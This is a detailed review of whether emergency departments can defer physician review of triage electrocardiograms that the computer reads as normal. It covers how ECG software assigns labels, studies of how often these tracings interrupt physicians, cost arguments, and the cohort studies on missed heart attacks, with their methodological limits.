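# Deferring physician review of electrocardiograms the computer reads as normal at emergency triage

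## What a triage electrocardiogram is and what deferring its review would change

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. In emergency departments, a nurse or technician records one, called the triage ECG, soon after arrival from anyone whose symptoms might come from the heart, usually before a physician has met the patient. Deutsch, Poroksy and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of Computer-interpreted “Normal” and “Otherwise Normal” ECG in Emergency Department Triage*, describe a typical protocol at a large Massachusetts hospital. It covers chest pain, palpitations, fainting, breathlessness, weakness, unusual fatigue, and pain in the jaw or upper abdomen. Because a heart attack can cause any of these symptoms, the protocol includes many patients, most of whom are not having one.

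The machine prints its own interpretation within seconds. Someone usually carries the page to a physician, who stops other work to look at it because professional guidance sets a ten-minute limit for recording and reading the ECG of a patient with chest pain. The dispute is over whether a physician must immediately review even the tracings that the machine labels normal.

### What the tracing shows

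A standard ECG uses ten electrodes, one on each limb and six across the chest. The machine combines their signals into twelve "leads", each showing the same heartbeat from a different angle. Different coronary arteries supply different parts of the heart muscle, so the leads that show a change can suggest which artery is affected.

Every normal beat starts with a small P wave, as the upper chambers activate. A sharp spike, the QRS complex, follows as the main pumping chambers, the ventricles, activate. The ST segment comes next, a nearly flat stretch during which all of the ventricular muscle is active and at roughly the same voltage. The T wave follows as the muscle recovers. An acute blockage shows up mostly in the ST segment and the T wave.

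Heart cells use energy to hold a voltage across their membranes. When a clot closes a coronary artery, the muscle it supplies runs short of oxygen and, within minutes, energy. Potassium leaks out of the cells, their resting voltage drifts, and they recover from each beat earlier than healthy cells. Current then flows between the affected and healthy muscle at points in the cycle when there should be almost none. In the leads that face the affected area, the T wave often grows tall and broad first, and then the ST segment rises. Leads that face the other way may show a mirror image, called reciprocal depression. If only the inner layer of the muscle is short of blood, the ST segment tends to sink or the T wave to turn upside down. An ECG can change so early because none of these effects requires any cells to have died.

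### STEMI, OMI, ACS and troponin

Acute coronary syndrome (ACS) is a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle. It includes heart attacks, in which muscle dies, and unstable angina, in which no measurable amount of muscle dies. Physicians tell the two apart by measuring troponin, a protein that dying heart cells release into the blood. Troponin takes time to rise, so a sample drawn on arrival can be normal in someone whose artery closed half an hour earlier. Hospitals therefore repeat the test some hours later.

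Troponin, measured by a blood test, can also be normal when an artery is dangerously narrowed but little or no heart muscle has died. Hassen, Costea and colleagues (2015), in *Isolated T Wave Inversion in Lead aVL*, report on a 69-year-old man with three days of chest pain and normal troponin. His T waves changed from one tracing to the next, and an angiogram (an X-ray of the arteries with injected dye) showed a 99% narrowing of the main artery at the front of the heart.

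ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI) is a heart attack whose ECG meets set thresholds of ST elevation and which calls for urgent reopening of the blocked artery. The usual criteria require at least 1 mm (0.1 millivolt) of elevation in two neighboring leads, and more in leads V2 and V3 on the front of the chest, where the threshold depends on age and sex. Smith, Meyers, Herman and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as “Normal” by Conventional Algorithms*, could not classify one tracing with 2 mm in V2 and 1.5 mm in V3 because the case report gave neither the patient's age nor sex.

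STEMI is thus a category of ECG that physicians use as a stand-in for what they want to find, a blocked artery. Occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI) is a heart attack from an acutely blocked or nearly blocked artery, whatever the ECG looks like. For research, Smith and colleagues require an acute heart attack with a rising or falling troponin, a culprit lesion that cardiologists treated, and poor flow through the artery on the angiogram. If flow was normal by the time of the angiogram or wasn't recorded, they accept evidence of a large infarct instead, either a very high troponin peak or a newly weak patch of heart wall on ultrasound. Physicians can't use this definition at triage, only afterwards to classify what the patient had.

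The two categories overlap only partly, so a count of missed STEMIs doesn't cover the same patients as a count of missed OMIs. Smith and colleagues cite a review in which 34% of patients with a non-STEMI heart attack had an occluded artery on the next day's angiogram. Arteries can close or reopen overnight, so the share occluded at triage may have been different. Smith, Meyers and Herman are prominent advocates of the OMI concept and hold shares in the company that makes the ECG software tested in their paper.

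### From voltages to a printed label

Most ECG machines run a rule-based program, which measures the waveform and applies fixed criteria. GE Healthcare's *Marquette 12SL ECG Analysis Program Physician's Guide* (2019) describes the full process for the 12SL program, which dates from 1980 and which Deutsch and colleagues used in their study.

The program first finds the heartbeats by filtering the ten-second recording, summing the signal across all twelve leads and marking a beat whenever the sum crosses a threshold. It then lines up beats of the same shape and takes the median, or middle, voltage at each instant to produce one clean representative beat per lead. The median works better than the average because a stray spike barely changes it. In the guide's example, readings of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 100 have an average of 26 and a median of 10.

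The program next marks where each wave begins and ends, then measures the height of the ST segment at three points: the end of the QRS complex, one sixteenth of a beat after it, and one eighth of a beat after it. At 60 beats a minute, the later two points fall about 63 and 125 milliseconds after the first. The program measures all heights relative to the voltage at the start of the QRS complex.

The program applies the criteria only after this. For ST elevation that suggests acute injury, the basic limit is 1 mm in the limb leads and 2 mm in most of the chest leads. Crossing the limit is usually not enough, because the program also takes into account how far the segment has risen, how large the rise is relative to the T wave, and whether other leads show reciprocal depression. This caution is needed because 91% of 6,014 healthy men in the US Air Force had 1 to 3 mm of ST elevation in at least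 one chest lead, and a program that treated each of them as having a heart attack would be useless. If a tracing meets the criteria, the machine prints a statement such as "ST elevation, consider inferior injury or acute infarct". It prints no statement for a blockage whose effects stay below every limit or take a form that no rule covers.

Nearly every statement carries a grade, and the worst single grade becomes the label for the whole tracing:

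- **Normal ECG.** The only statement is, for example, "normal sinus rhythm".
- **Otherwise normal ECG.** There is a minor departure, such as a slow but regular heartbeat (sinus bradycardia).
- **Borderline ECG.** The worst statement has a grade between "otherwise normal" and "abnormal".
- **Abnormal ECG.** At least one statement has the top grade. A slow rhythm, some extra beats and an enlarged left ventricle together come out as abnormal because of the ventricle alone.

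So a computer-normal reading means that no rule detected anything worse to report, and it depends on which rules were running. The 12SL program has an optional "screening" mode, off by default, that suppresses statements of lower urgency or lower confidence, including "possible inferior infarct" and "ST elevation, consider early repolarization, pericarditis, or injury". GE Healthcare notes that with the mode on, a tracing that would have been "abnormal" because of the heart's electrical axis prints as "normal". Any hospital that planned to sort tracings by label would need to know how its machines are set.

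Two similar tracings can also get different labels. GE Healthcare says it is not unusual for one tracing to narrowly meet a criterion that another narrowly misses, with no significant difference between the waveforms. The labels are not standard either. Burdick electrocardiographs use "normal", "atypical", "borderline" and "abnormal". Researchers also differ in which labels they count as normal. Some count only "normal ECG", while Deutsch and colleagues included "otherwise normal".

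A neural-network model learns to classify electrocardiograms from labelled tracings rather than applying criteria written in advance. The main studies in favor of deferral tested rule-based programs.

### One patient, two workflows

Suppose a man walks in at 2:00 p.m. with chest pain. At 2:06 a technician records an ECG, and the printout reads "normal sinus rhythm, normal ECG".

Under immediate review, the technician now looks for an attending physician, who may be examining someone else or on the telephone. Villarroel, Houghton and colleagues (2021), in *A prospective analysis of time to screen protocol ECGs*, reported a median of 2.8 minutes to get a tracing checked. The physician glances at the page for signs of STEMI, signs it and returns to the earlier task. The technician puts the page in the chart. By about 2:10 a physician has seen the man's tracing but has not seen him. The man returns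 to the waiting room, and at 4:00 the physician who treats him reads the ECG again, this time with his history available.

Under deferral, everything is the same until 2:06. The technician then sees the label and files the page, and no physician looks at it until one sees the patient at 4:00. If the label had been "borderline" or "abnormal", the technician would have gone to find a physician as before. At the hospital where Deutsch and colleagues worked, about 60% of triage tracings have one of those two labels, so deferral there would affect the other 40%, or a smaller share if it covered only "normal".

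The added delay for this man is an hour and fifty minutes. In general, it runs from when a physician would have glanced at the tracing to when a physician sees the patient, which is nearly the whole wait. That might be five minutes on a quiet morning or four hours on a bad evening. The program's accuracy determines how often a dangerous tracing is deferred, and the queue determines how long it then goes unreviewed. Physicians would most like to be spared interruptions during crowded hours, so deferral would help a department most when a wrong label would do the most harm. The wait also gets longer if triage staff move a patient down the queue because of a "normal" label.

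Early physician review can also lead to further tests. Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, a teaching site run by the same Stephen Smith, describes a 30-year-old man with severe chest pain whose first tracing worried the emergency physician who reviewed it. The physician ordered a second, which was recorded fifteen minutes after the first and plainly showed a STEMI. Cardiologists found one of his coronary arteries completely blocked. According to the post, he might have waited hours if staff at a busy triage desk had trusted the computer. That wait would also have delayed the second tracing. Smith chose the case to make a point, so it shows how a delay could happen but not how often.

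### Three different proposals

Arguments about "not reviewing normal ECGs" often run together proposals that differ a good deal in risk.

*Later review* keeps the separate check at triage but moves it to a better moment. Core EM, an emergency medicine education site, mentions that staff can hold the page until the physician is changing tasks. The delay then depends on how long the current task lasts, not on how long the patient waits.

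Deferral usually means *no separate triage review*, in which computer-normal tracings skip the extra check and the physician reads the ECG when assessing the patient. Tabner, Jones and colleagues (2021) pose the question in these terms in *Can an ECG performed during emergency department triage and interpreted as normal*. Hughes, Lewis and colleagues (2017) suggest much the same in *Safety of Computer Interpretation of Normal Triage Electrocardiograms*, where they propose limiting immediate review to tracings that the computer classifies as abnormal.

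*No physician review at all*, the most radical version, would make the computer's reading final. The main studies do not propose this, and Deutsch and colleagues expressly say that their results should not encourage physicians to skip reading the ECG. The manufacturer, GE Healthcare, also rules it out. Under its *Marquette 12SL ECG Analysis Program Statement of Validation and Accuracy* (2007), every computer interpretation is marked "unconfirmed" until a physician edits it. Critics do not always distinguish deferring review from eliminating it. Smith and colleagues, for example, summarize the case for deferral as the claim that a physician "need not review the triage ECG", which a reader could easily take to mean no review at all.

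In practice, though, deferral can mean no review for some patients. Of the 2,275 people in the study by Deutsch and colleagues, nine left without being seen. An emergency physician had already checked their tracings, but under deferral they would have left before that happened.

### How studies score a "normal" label

A *reference standard* is whatever researchers treat as the truth when they judge whether the computer was right. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition whom the test flags. *Negative predictive value* (NPV) is the share of computer-normal readings that are free of the target finding.

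When a condition is rare, NPV can be much higher than sensitivity. Suppose 20 of 5,000 triage tracings come from patients with a blocked artery, and the program labels 2,000 tracings normal, including 5 of those 20. The NPV is 1,995 out of 2,000, or 99.75%, while the sensitivity is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Both figures are correct, but the NPV sounds much more reassuring. Deutsch and colleagues could report only an NPV because they collected no data on the tracings that the computer called borderline or abnormal, so they could not know the total number of heart attacks.

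Whether the computer has read an ECG correctly can depend on the reference standard. GE Healthcare checks statements that name a disease, such as myocardial infarction, against evidence from outside the ECG, including catheterization and blood enzymes, and checks descriptive statements against a physician's reading. The company also accepts that some patients with an acute heart attack have a normal-looking ECG, and argues that making the program flag them would only cause false alarms in other patients. If the computer labels such an ECG normal, the label is correct when judged against a cardiologist's reading but a miss when judged against an angiogram that shows a blocked artery.

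## How often triage electrocardiograms interrupt physicians, and what interruptions do

The argument for deferral is that interrupting physicians for triage ECGs could cause mistakes in the care of other patients. We have decent figures for how often these interruptions happen, but it is much less clear whether they cause mistakes. Very little of the evidence on mistakes concerns ECG interruptions.

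### Counting the interruptions

Villarroel and colleagues counted interruptions at Baystate Medical Center, the Massachusetts hospital where Deutsch and colleagues also worked. For four months, technicians carried each triage ECG to an attending physician and logged the time when they got back to triage. They collected 1,768 tracings, and the researchers report an average of 14.6 physician interruptions a day. Over four months, 1,768 tracings is also about 14.6 a day, so the researchers seem to have counted every tracing as an interruption, whatever the physician was doing when it arrived. The figure also looks like a total for the department rather than for each physician. The median of 2.8 minutes per tracing is technician time, since nobody timed the physicians.

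Ioannides, Brownstein and colleagues timed emergency physicians' ECG readings in *Quantifying Emergency Physician Interruptions due to Electrocardiogram Review*. A research assistant followed 20 physicians for one shift each, about 150 hours in all, and logged every change of task. The physicians read 211 ECGs, or 1.4 an hour, and spent less than 30 seconds on three quarters of them. Physicians covering the sickest patients read 2.8 an hour, and their ECGs more often came several in a row. The researchers counted a reading as an interruption only if the physician went straight back to the earlier task, and 102 of the 211 readings (48%) met that definition. Two thirds of those 102 interrupted work on the electronic medical record, and about a fifth interrupted conversations with staff.

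This definition excludes readings that make a physician forget the earlier task and start a different one, although these are the interruptions most likely to hurt someone. Henreid (2026) explains in *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow*, a later analysis of the same shifts, that the observer waited outside patients' rooms and logged all the time inside as patient care. The observer would therefore have missed any tracing a technician brought to the bedside. On the other hand, the count of 211 readings overstates triage interruptions because it was not limited to triage ECGs. All the shifts were day shifts at one Los Angeles hospital, and the physicians had volunteered.

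*In response to “Emergency physicians should interpret every triage ECG”* (Holmes, Winters and Bing, 2022), a letter defending deferral, cites a higher figure, with triage ECGs pulling the physician away from another medical task 74% of the time. It seems that between half and three quarters of tracings interrupt a task and the rest reach a physician between tasks.

The number of triage ECGs also varies widely between hospitals. Noll and colleagues found 608 in eight days at a Detroit hospital, or 76 a day, which is five times the Baystate figure.

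### What deferral would save

At Baystate, the computer read 33.7% of the tracings as "normal" and another 11.2% as "otherwise normal". Deferring review of the "normal" tracings would have removed about 4.9 of the 14.6 daily interruptions, and deferring both groups would have removed about 6.6. At 2.8 minutes per interruption, technicians would have regained roughly 14 minutes a day under the first rule and 18 under the second.

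The saving looks even smaller for a single physician. The Los Angeles physicians had 102 ECG interruptions in about 150 hours, or 0.7 an hour. If all those tracings came from triage and the computer called a third of them normal, as at Baystate, deferral would spare each physician about one interruption every four hours. Some of the tracings presumably did not come from triage, so the actual saving would be smaller.

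Deferral would save physicians very little time. In Henreid's analysis, physicians spent a median of 3.8 minutes per shift reading ECGs, or 0.7% of the shift, so dropping a third of the readings would save each of them a little more than a minute per shift. Any real benefit has to come from interrupting physicians less often.

Deferral would remove more deliveries in a busier department. If the computer called the same share of tracings normal in Detroit, deferral there would remove about 26 deliveries a day. But that share also varies. It was 26% in the cohort that Hughes and colleagues studied, and *Accuracy of machine electrocardiogram interpretation and implementation of a de-prioritization protocol* (Stanley, Sonksen and colleagues, 2025) reports 51% for an emergency department in northwest England with a different make of machine. A hospital would therefore need to count its own tracings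 to know how many deliveries deferral would remove.

### Whether interruptions cause errors

Psychologists' plausible explanation for the harm interruptions do is that the physician has to hold the unfinished task in short-term memory while dealing with the new one, and forgets some of it. In *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation*, Soares, Price and colleagues summarize earlier research showing that interruptions are worst when they are long, arrive in the middle of a task, or draw on the same mental resources as the task. A glance at an ECG is at least short. *Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making* cites research in which people failed to return to the original task 13 to 18% of the time.

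The most direct evidence from emergency medicine comes from a teaching hospital in Sydney, where observers shadowed 36 emergency physicians for 120 hours. A pharmacist who had not seen the observers' notes then checked the medication orders the physicians had written and found 208 errors in 239 orders. Of these errors, 181 were legal or procedural, such as a missing unit or an unapproved abbreviation, and 27 were clinical, such as a drug that was wrong for the patient's disease. Physicians made clinical errors at 2.82 times the usual rate when someone interrupted them while they were prescribing. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.23 to 6.49, so the true effect could be anything from a modest increase to a sixfold one. Interruptions made no clear difference to procedural errors.

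This finding is real, but it is weak evidence in the argument about ECGs. The observers only recorded interruptions, and a complicated patient may bring both more interruptions and harder prescriptions. The researchers adjusted for some differences, including the physician's seniority, but they had few errors to work with. In the same analysis, physicians who had slept less than usual had a clinical error rate more than 16 times as high, based on only 11 observation sessions. An effect that large suggests that the estimates are unstable. No error was rated worse than moderate in severity. The study also did not separate ECGs from the many other reasons colleagues interrupted these physicians, which they did about eight times an hour.

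The Sydney result can be roughly applied to Baystate, where deferral would hold back 4.9 tracings a day. If the Los Angeles proportions held there, 48% of readings would interrupt something, and two thirds of those would interrupt work on the electronic record. That is fewer than two interruptions of computer work a day across the whole department, and physicians spend only part of their computer time prescribing. Even if each such interruption nearly tripled the risk of a clinical error in the order on the screen, deferral would prevent only a small number of errors. The number could be several times larger in a department like Detroit's. This estimate mixes figures from three hospitals and ignores interruptions at the bedside, so it gives an order of magnitude at most.

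Experiments, in which researchers decide who gets interrupted, have mostly failed to reproduce the harm. Soares and colleagues cite trials in medication ordering, surgical procedures and clinical decision-making that found no link between interruptions and errors. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* describes three more experiments that also failed to show an effect. However, *Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making* cites a study in which radiology residents were 12% more likely to have made diagnostic errors in their final reports after interruptions. It also cites work suggesting that interrupted emergency physicians take longer to reach a diagnosis but are no less accurate. Experiments may also be too easy to reveal the harm, because a volunteer working through a written case for an hour isn't looking after a dozen patients.

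Soares and colleagues ran the only experiment that used triage ECGs, at Baystate. Thirty-five physicians, from interns to attendings, watched videos that imitated a medical student presenting complicated patients. Once a minute the video paused, and the physician had 15 seconds to look at a paper ECG, chest X-ray or laboratory result from an unknown patient in triage and decide whether it required action. Afterwards they watched other videos without interruption, then read a second set of results with no time limit. Each set included 13 ECGs, five of which showed a STEMI.

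The physicians read about 89% of the tracings correctly when switching tasks and 91% when not, a difference that chance could easily produce. When they felt unsure of a reading, though, they were less accurate if interrupted. Everyone did the interrupted round first, so practice could have raised scores in the uninterrupted round and made interruptions look more harmful than they are. The study had enough participants to detect a ten-point drop in accuracy but could have missed a drop of two or three points.

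Soares and colleagues measured how well the physicians read the ECGs. Supporters of deferral worry about the patient whose care the physician breaks off, so the experiment measured the wrong task for the dispute about deferral. The physicians did take a written test on the videos, but the researchers used the scores only as a possible predictor of ECG accuracy.

Physicians in the study missed nearly one STEMI in five whether or not they were switching tasks, and they found heart attacks in the inferior wall (the underside of the heart) especially difficult. The tracings came from a teaching collection and may have been harder than usual, but the quick look that deferral would postpone is still an imperfect safeguard.

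Reviews of the wider literature reach similar conclusions. Danesh, Sasangohar and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic review of interruptions in the emergency department work environment*, found 44 studies published from 2013 to 2020. Half only described or counted interruptions, without measuring their consequences. Five connected interruptions with clinical errors, two of them only by anecdote, and the reviewers concluded that studies documenting such a link are "mostly absent". The evidence for lesser harms is better. In one of the studies, about a third of the observed interruptions distinctly delayed care. *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work*, a systematic review from 2026, likewise collects reports of fragmented work, slower triage, information lost at handover and trouble resuming tasks. Holmes and colleagues' statement that interruptions "are known to result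 in a substantial number of medical errors" goes further than this evidence.

A department could settle the matter by counting errors before and after it stopped showing physicians computer-normal tracings, but none appears to have done so. Stanley and colleagues came closest, since their hospital introduced such a protocol. They compared five days before the change with five days after it, but they measured how long patients waited between the ECG and their arrival in a same-day care unit rather than errors. The mean wait fell from 9.88 hours to 3.42.

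It is hard to see how the protocol alone could explain such a large improvement, since reading an ECG takes seconds. Patients may have been waiting for a clinician to sign the ECG, in which case dropping the signature would have removed that wait. But there was no comparison group, five days is a short period, and the researchers warn that a new computer record system had made the recorded times less reliable. They did not measure interruptions or errors, and they ask for further research on interruptions before other hospitals adopt the protocol widely.

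### What it costs to find a heart attack

Some physicians object to the number of triage ECGs because of their cost as well as the attention they take. In *The utility of the triage electrocardiogram*, Noll and colleagues (2018) reviewed eight days of records from 2013 at the Detroit hospital. After they excluded 70 patients with very slow or very fast heartbeats, 538 tracings remained, and none showed a STEMI. Sixteen of the patients had a non-STEMI heart attack, and one of the 538 developed the ECG changes of a STEMI later, while still in the department. Physicians saw no need to order a troponin test for a quarter of the patients.

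The hospital charged $125 to record and interpret an ECG, and its emergency department diagnosed about 50 STEMIs a year. The researchers calculated that ECG charges came to $54,295 for each STEMI, which implies about 21,700 triage ECGs a year. They concluded that the guidelines calling for these ECGs should be reexamined.

Stephen Smith responded on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, in *Another Inadequate Paper Published on Triage ECGs, whose Conclusions Need Scrutiny*. He argued that eight days was too short for a hospital that sees one STEMI a week, and he is right. At 50 STEMIs a year, an eight-day period would average 1.1, and about one in three such periods would have none, even if all these patients came through triage. He also objected that the researchers had not looked at angiograms, so they could not say how many of the 16 patients with non-STEMI heart attacks had a blocked artery.

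Smith's main objection was to the $125, because what an American hospital charges for a service has almost no relation to what the service costs. An assistant who earned $50,000 a year and only recorded ECGs, at ten minutes each, could record more than 10,000 a year, which makes the labor about $5 per tracing. Smith rounded this up generously to $20 to cover everything else. His own hospital records 8,000 triage ECGs a year and finds 30 STEMIs among patients who walk in, plus at least five blocked arteries that don't meet STEMI criteria. He put the cost at no more than $5,700 for each of the 35. He based that on a total of $200,000, but 8,000 tracings at $20 come to $160,000, or about $4,600 each for the 35, which helps his case.

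Smith has the stronger argument, but neither calculation is about deferral. Noll and colleagues ask whether hospitals should record so many ECGs, whereas deferral would save only the cost of showing the computer-normal ones to a physician immediately. If a third of Smith's 8,000 tracings are computer-normal, that is about 2,700 a year. At his figures of 2.8 minutes each and an assistant's wage, carrying them to a physician costs roughly $3,500 a year. Reading them, at 30 seconds each, takes physicians about 22 hours. These amounts are trivial for a hospital, so the case for deferral has to rest on how the interruptions affect other patients, which neither calculation includes. Noll and colleagues did call for studies of how long physicians spend away from their tasks and what mistakes they make in the tasks they leave.

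### Cutting other interruptions first

Asked whether he wants to see a tracing that the computer calls normal, Smith answers on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog that he'd "rather be bothered". Supporters of immediate review can also argue that efforts to reduce interruptions should start with something other than ECGs, and the numbers give this argument some support. At the Sydney physicians' rate of 7.9 interruptions an hour, deferral would remove about 3% of interruptions if it saved each physician one every four hours. At a Toronto hospital, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, half of all interruptions to emergency physicians came from nurses and a third from other physicians. In Los Angeles, physicians spent 16% of the shift talking with staff and almost 10% on the phone.

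Some interruptions are avoidable. *Reducing Interruptions From Non Urgent Secure Texts in the Hospital*, by Liang, Phillips and colleagues, describes a messaging system that let staff send non-urgent texts silently and let physicians mark themselves as busy. Hospitalists, the physicians who care for ward patients, reported that their interruptions fell from 6.1 an hour to 2.6, and the researchers found no safety problems from delayed messages. The fall is self-reported, and it is suspiciously large given that only 13% of messages were sent silently. Results from wards also may not carry over to an emergency department. But even a tenth of that reduction would be more than deferral could achieve for the Los Angeles physicians.

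A department could also reduce ECG interruptions without relying on the computer's label. In Detroit, 63 of the 538 tracings came from patients who did not meet the hospital's criteria for a triage ECG. Following the criteria would have removed about eight tracings a day, more than deferral would remove at Baystate. This also carries a risk, because about one of those 63 patients had a heart attack. Ioannides and colleagues suggest fitting ECG review more naturally into the physician's work, which would keep the review early but make it somewhat less disruptive.

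The argument for reducing other interruptions first is weak in that it is based on their number and not their value. A nurse who interrupts may be reporting that a patient has got worse, and a rule that stopped her could do more harm than the interruption. The Sydney researchers warn that blanket efforts to cut interruptions may be unsafe for similar reasons. Supporters of deferral can argue that a computer-normal tracing is about the least informative thing anyone brings to a physician, since Deutsch and colleagues found no STEMI or other ACS among the 2,275 patients they studied. If that holds up elsewhere, removing even 3% of interruptions might be worthwhile, because it would do almost no harm. But if some of those tracings come from patients with a blocked artery, the saving is far too small to justify missing many of them.

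## Studies that followed patients whose electrocardiogram the computer called normal

Four teams, publishing between 2017 and 2024, collected a total of 4,537 emergency department electrocardiograms that the computer had read as normal. They checked what the patients turned out to have, to learn how often the computer had missed a heart attack. They found very few heart attacks, and all four teams favored deferring physician review, with varying confidence. Most of the debate since has been about whether their methods could have detected a missed heart attack.

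The question is older than the worry about interruptions. Mulcahy, Mulcahy and Reardon (1986), in *Can a computer diagnosis of “Normal ECG” be trusted?*, wanted a machine reliable enough that staff could hand patients a normal tracing and its report immediately, avoiding the reporting delay and the cost of postage. This seems to mean no physician review at all, but patients who could otherwise wait for a posted report were presumably not having a heart attack, whereas some patients at triage are.

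### The four cohorts

Hughes and colleagues collected triage ECGs at the University of North Carolina for 16 weeks from November 2014. GE's 12SL program called 222 of the 855 tracings normal, and the cardiologists who gave the final readings disagreed about 13 of them. The researchers showed those 13 to two emergency physicians who did not know the purpose of the study and asked whether anything in the tracings would change triage care. One physician flagged one tracing and wrote "bed immediately". The researchers counted only that reading as wrong, which left 221 of 222 correct, and reported a negative predictive value of 99%.

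REBEL EM's *Triage ECGs*, a review on an emergency medicine education site, adds that the hospital sent this patient home and that a stress test the next day was normal. The one error in the study may therefore have been a false alarm by the physician. REBEL EM also notes that the team collected 222 computer-normal tracings, short of the 379 it needed for the precision it wanted. The whole collection included only five STEMIs, so the program had few chances to miss one.

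Winters, Dhillon and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent cardiac outcomes in patients with normal electrocardiograms in the emergency department*, reviewed the records of 989 adults whose ECGs the computer had read as normal. The main outcome was cardiac catheterization within four hours of arrival, and no patient had it. In this procedure, a cardiologist threads a thin tube into the heart's arteries to examine or open them. Cardiologists disagreed with the computer about 184 tracings, and the researchers classed 60 of these differences (6.1% of the cohort) as potentially significant. Most involved the ST segment or the T wave, and in ten the cardiologist mentioned possible ischemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The hospital admitted 21 of those 60 patients.

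Some patients in the cohort had serious coronary disease. According to Emergency Medical Minute, a teaching podcast, six later had a catheterization and two of them needed a procedure. One received three stents in a graft from an earlier bypass operation. The other, who already had an outpatient catheterization booked, was admitted and had bypass surgery.

In the largest cohort, from Baystate, Deutsch and colleagues found no STEMI or other ACS among 2,275 patients. The computer read 1,170 of the tracings as "normal" and 1,105 as "otherwise normal". Cardiologists disagreed with the computer about 74 of them and did not read any as a STEMI. The median age was 47, chest pain was the reason for the ECG in 58% of patients, and the hospital admitted only 32 patients for any reason. DiFabio and Patel, who reviewed the paper for the digest JournalFeed, give disagreement rates of 3.3% for "normal"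 and 3.1% for "otherwise normal". By this measure, "otherwise normal" was as reliable as "normal", which matters because deferring review for both labels covers more patients.

*Safety and accuracy of the computer interpretation of normal ECGs at triage* (Langlois-Carbonneau, Dufresne and colleagues, 2024) covers one year of triage ECGs at Charles-Le Moyne Hospital in Quebec. The researchers collected 1,220 that the computer read as normal, of which 1,051 were eligible. Emergency physicians, reading in real time, agreed with the computer on 1,028 of the eligible ECGs, and cardiologists, reading later, agreed on 1,037. The researchers recorded a relevant change in management for three patients (0.29%). Physicians sent two of them urgently to the catheterization laboratory, including one whose final diagnosis of STEMI is disputed. They moved the third to the resuscitation area, and that patient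 had an angiogram the next day.

A newer and smaller cohort comes from the English hospital where Stanley and colleagues introduced deferral. Of 302 consecutive tracings from a Mindray machine, the computer called 153 normal. Two cardiologists then read them all without seeing the computer's interpretation or each other's. Both judged 106 of the 153 normal, they disagreed about 38, and neither judged the other nine normal. The researchers counted a computer reading as correct if at least one cardiologist agreed with it, which gives an NPV of 94.1%. Requiring both to agree would have given 69%. The researchers report that the tracings the cardiologists disagreed about would not have needed immediate review.

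| Study | Site | Software | Computer-normal tracings | Reference standard | Outcome counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | University of North Carolina | GE 12SL | 222 | Cardiologist's reading, then two emergency physicians | Finding that would change triage | 1 of 222 |
| Winters and colleagues | One hospital | — | 989 | Hospital records | Catheterization within four hours | 0 of 989 |
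| Deutsch and colleagues | Baystate, Massachusetts | GE 12SL | 2,275, including "otherwise normal" | Cardiologist's reading and discharge diagnosis | STEMI or other ACS | 0 of 2,275 |
| Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues | Charles-Le Moyne, Quebec | GE 12SL | 1,051 | Physicians' readings, and charts where they differed from the computer | Relevant change in management | 3 of 1,051 |
| Stanley and colleagues | East Lancashire, England | Mindray | 153 | Two cardiologists' readings | Neither cardiologist agrees | 9 of 153 |

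Each team counted something different, so the results column does not rank the programs, and adding its rows together would be a mistake.

### Whether the cardiologists were an independent check

Cardiologists disagreed with 1.3% of the computer-normal readings in Quebec, 3.3% at Baystate, 5.9% in North Carolina and 19% in the cohort of Winters and colleagues. In Lancashire, at least one of the two cardiologists disagreed with 31%. The three lowest figures are for the same computer program but differ more than fourfold. Some of that difference may come from different patients or software versions, and some probably comes from how cardiologists review the electrocardiograms.

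In many hospitals, the cardiologist receives the ECG with the computer's interpretation attached and accepts or edits it. According to REBEL EM, the original readers in North Carolina could see the computer's interpretation. The Baystate cardiologists didn't know about the study, but they were entering the hospital's official readings by its standard procedure, so they may well have seen the computer's interpretation too. The Lancashire cardiologists did not see it, and they disagreed with the computer most often. That comparison is rough, because Lancashire used a different machine and had two readers, which gave twice as many chances for disagreement as one.

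Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025), in *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, compared the 12SL program's text with the final report for 159,630 ECGs at a Los Angeles hospital. Physicians changed 31% of the reports. They removed a term related to ischemia 7,290 times and added one only 869 times. A program that mentions ischemia too readily would produce much of this imbalance even if its text did not influence the physicians. But a comparison with cardiologists' readings reveals a heart attack the program missed only if the cardiologist adds a finding to a normal report, and physicians seldom made that kind of edit.

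### Cardiologist's reading or patient's outcome

Jesse McLaren, an associate editor of Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, objects to using cardiologists as the reference standard at all. McLaren's *Chest pain and computer 'normal' ECG. Wait for troponin?* describes a 50-year-old who came to triage after an hour of chest pain. The 12SL program called the ECG normal. The cardiologist who gave the final reading, without knowing the outcome, reported only a non-specific abnormality of the ST segment and T wave. The first troponin was normal.

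However, an emergency physician had seen the tracing immediately and recognized a blocked artery on the side of the heart. The angiogram showed a 99% blockage with very little flow, and the second troponin was 4,000 ng/L (upper limit of normal 26). The computer's error was minor when judged against the cardiologist's reading, but the angiogram showed that the computer had missed a heart attack.

McLaren is right that the outcome is the better standard. The objection counts heavily against Stanley and colleagues, who had no outcomes, and against Hughes and colleagues, who started from the cardiologist's reading and showed emergency physicians only the disputed tracings. It counts less against the other two studies that used cardiologists. Deutsch and colleagues would have found the case because they looked at discharge diagnoses, and the patient's was STEMI. The Quebec researchers would have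 counted the physician's decision as another change in management.

The Quebec study has a different weakness because Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues gathered outcomes only for patients whose ECG a physician had read differently from the computer. If the computer, the emergency physician and the cardiologist all missed the same blocked artery, the ECG would count as correctly read as normal, so the study's figure of three in 1,051 is a minimum.

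Winters and colleagues avoided the cardiologist problem by using an event, catheterization within four hours, but that event happens only if a physician suspects a blocked artery. If nobody does, no catheterization takes place and the case counts in favor of deferral. The two patients who had procedures later may have been stable enough to wait, and one of them had a catheterization planned anyway, but a four-hour cutoff can't show whether a patient waited safely or too long.

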